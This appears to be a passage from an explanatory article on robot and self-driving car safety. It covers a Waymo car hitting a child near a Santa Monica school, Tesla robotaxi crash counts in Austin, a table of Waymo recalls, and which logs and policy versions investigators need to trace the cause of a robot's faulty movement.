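On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car without a safety driver hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) states that the child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), she had got out of the last of five cars queuing at an intersection and crossed quickly between it and the car ahead.

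According to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*, Waymo said its car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting a child. The braking removed about seven-eighths of the car's kinetic energy, so it probably prevented a worse injury.

NHTSA is asking whether the car should have been going more slowly in the first place, with a school nearby and children about. A small difference could have mattered. Constant braking over a given distance takes the same amount off the square of the speed, whatever the starting speed. Here that amount was

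17² − 6² = 253

and the square root of 253 is about 16. With the same braking over the same distance, a car approaching at 15 miles per hour would have stopped before reaching the child. The speeds are approximate and come from the company, and a slower car would also have been in a different place when she ran out.

The unsafe choice, if there was one, may therefore have come several seconds before the emergency. The public record doesn't show whether it came from a learned policy, a hand-written rule for school zones or a speed limit stored in the map.

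### Crash counts and repeated recalls

Tesla's robotaxis had 14 crashes in Austin between the service's launch in June 2025 and January 2026, according to data that CBS News took from the company's reports to NHTSA. Two caused minor injuries. In the five most recent crashes, the cars hit another vehicle or a fixed object, with property damage but no reported injuries.

CBS News doesn't give the distance driven, so these figures don't give a crash rate. The rate would be one crash per 50,000 miles if the cars had covered 700,000 miles, and one per 500,000 if they had covered seven million. The count also doesn't separate crashes caused by the software from those caused by other drivers, and it provides almost no evidence about how Tesla trained the software.

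Waymo's recalls describe particular errors in more detail. The table shows how the company first responded to each one, based on the 2025 recall filing, two NHTSA notices, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

| Recall | What the cars did | First response |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Drove on while a school bus was still signalling | Software update |
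| May 2026 | Slowed, then drove into standing water on faster roads | Stricter weather limits and new maps |
| June 2026 | Entered closed freeway construction zones | Restrictions on freeway driving |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving |
| November 2026 | Failed to stay stopped for police hand signals | Software update |

For floods and closed freeways, Waymo first restricted where or when the cars could drive. Like a fence around a robot, this removes the immediate danger but doesn't correct the fault in how the software chooses its actions. Cars entered closed lanes again after the June recall. Rivers reports eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, without collisions or injuries. The two November recalls each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet.

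California had by then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. A spokesperson for the state's motor vehicle department called the cars' repeated entries into active construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety". Nobody was injured, but a car that drives through a work zone puts people at risk whether or not it hits anyone. The recalls identify faulty behaviour only in the software as a whole, so the cause could be a missed traffic cone, an outdated map or a bad driving decision.

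### The records an investigator needs

If a machine logs what each of its parts received and sent, an investigator can compare neighbouring entries to narrow down the source of a bad movement.

| Comparison | Likely explanation if the two differ |
|---|---|
| Sensor readings and an outside video | A faulty sensor or a wrong estimate of position |
| The policy's output and the command that reached the motors | A filter, a fixed routine or an operator changed it |
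| The command and the joint's measured movement | A motor or gear failed, or something blocked the joint |

If all three pairs agree, the policy chose the movement from correct readings and the machine carried it out. The investigator then has to check what the policy was asked to do, because a kick that someone requested is a different error from a kick that happens while the robot is trying to stand up.

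The exact version of the policy matters because a small update can change its behaviour, as Waymo's August release did. Some policies include more than one file. The capoeira policy, for example, consists of two networks that work only together, plus the matching list of sensor inputs and set of recorded movements. If a user combines files from different versions, the robot could move wrongly even if no file is faulty.

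With the log and the right version of the policy, an investigator can feed the recorded readings back into the policy without a simulator. A policy that chooses actions without randomness should produce the recorded commands again. If it doesn't, another program was probably in control or the log is incomplete.

Investigators need a simulator to find out what would have happened under different conditions. For the G1, they could simulate the fall again with nobody holding the robot, or with a get-up policy trained to move more gently. If the kicks disappear only with the gentler policy, Chen's explanation becomes much stronger. The result still depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces a robot lying on the floor with its limbs touching a person.

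To estimate how often such accidents happen, investigators also need to know how many hours a robot operated, or how many miles a car drove and how many relevant encounters it had. Viral videos don't provide these totals. The news rarely covers a robot that falls and lies still, and more people film humanoids as more of them perform in public. Suppose learned controllers injured five people in 10,000 hours of shows and fixed routines injured one person in 1,000 hours. The learned controllers would have caused five times as many injuries but at half the rate.

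In the January school-bus case, investigators had the query the car sent, the assistant's answer and video of the bus, so they could rule out the most obvious suspicion about the software. A few seconds of recorded motor commands and the name of the active policy could let investigators do the same for the kick in the nose.
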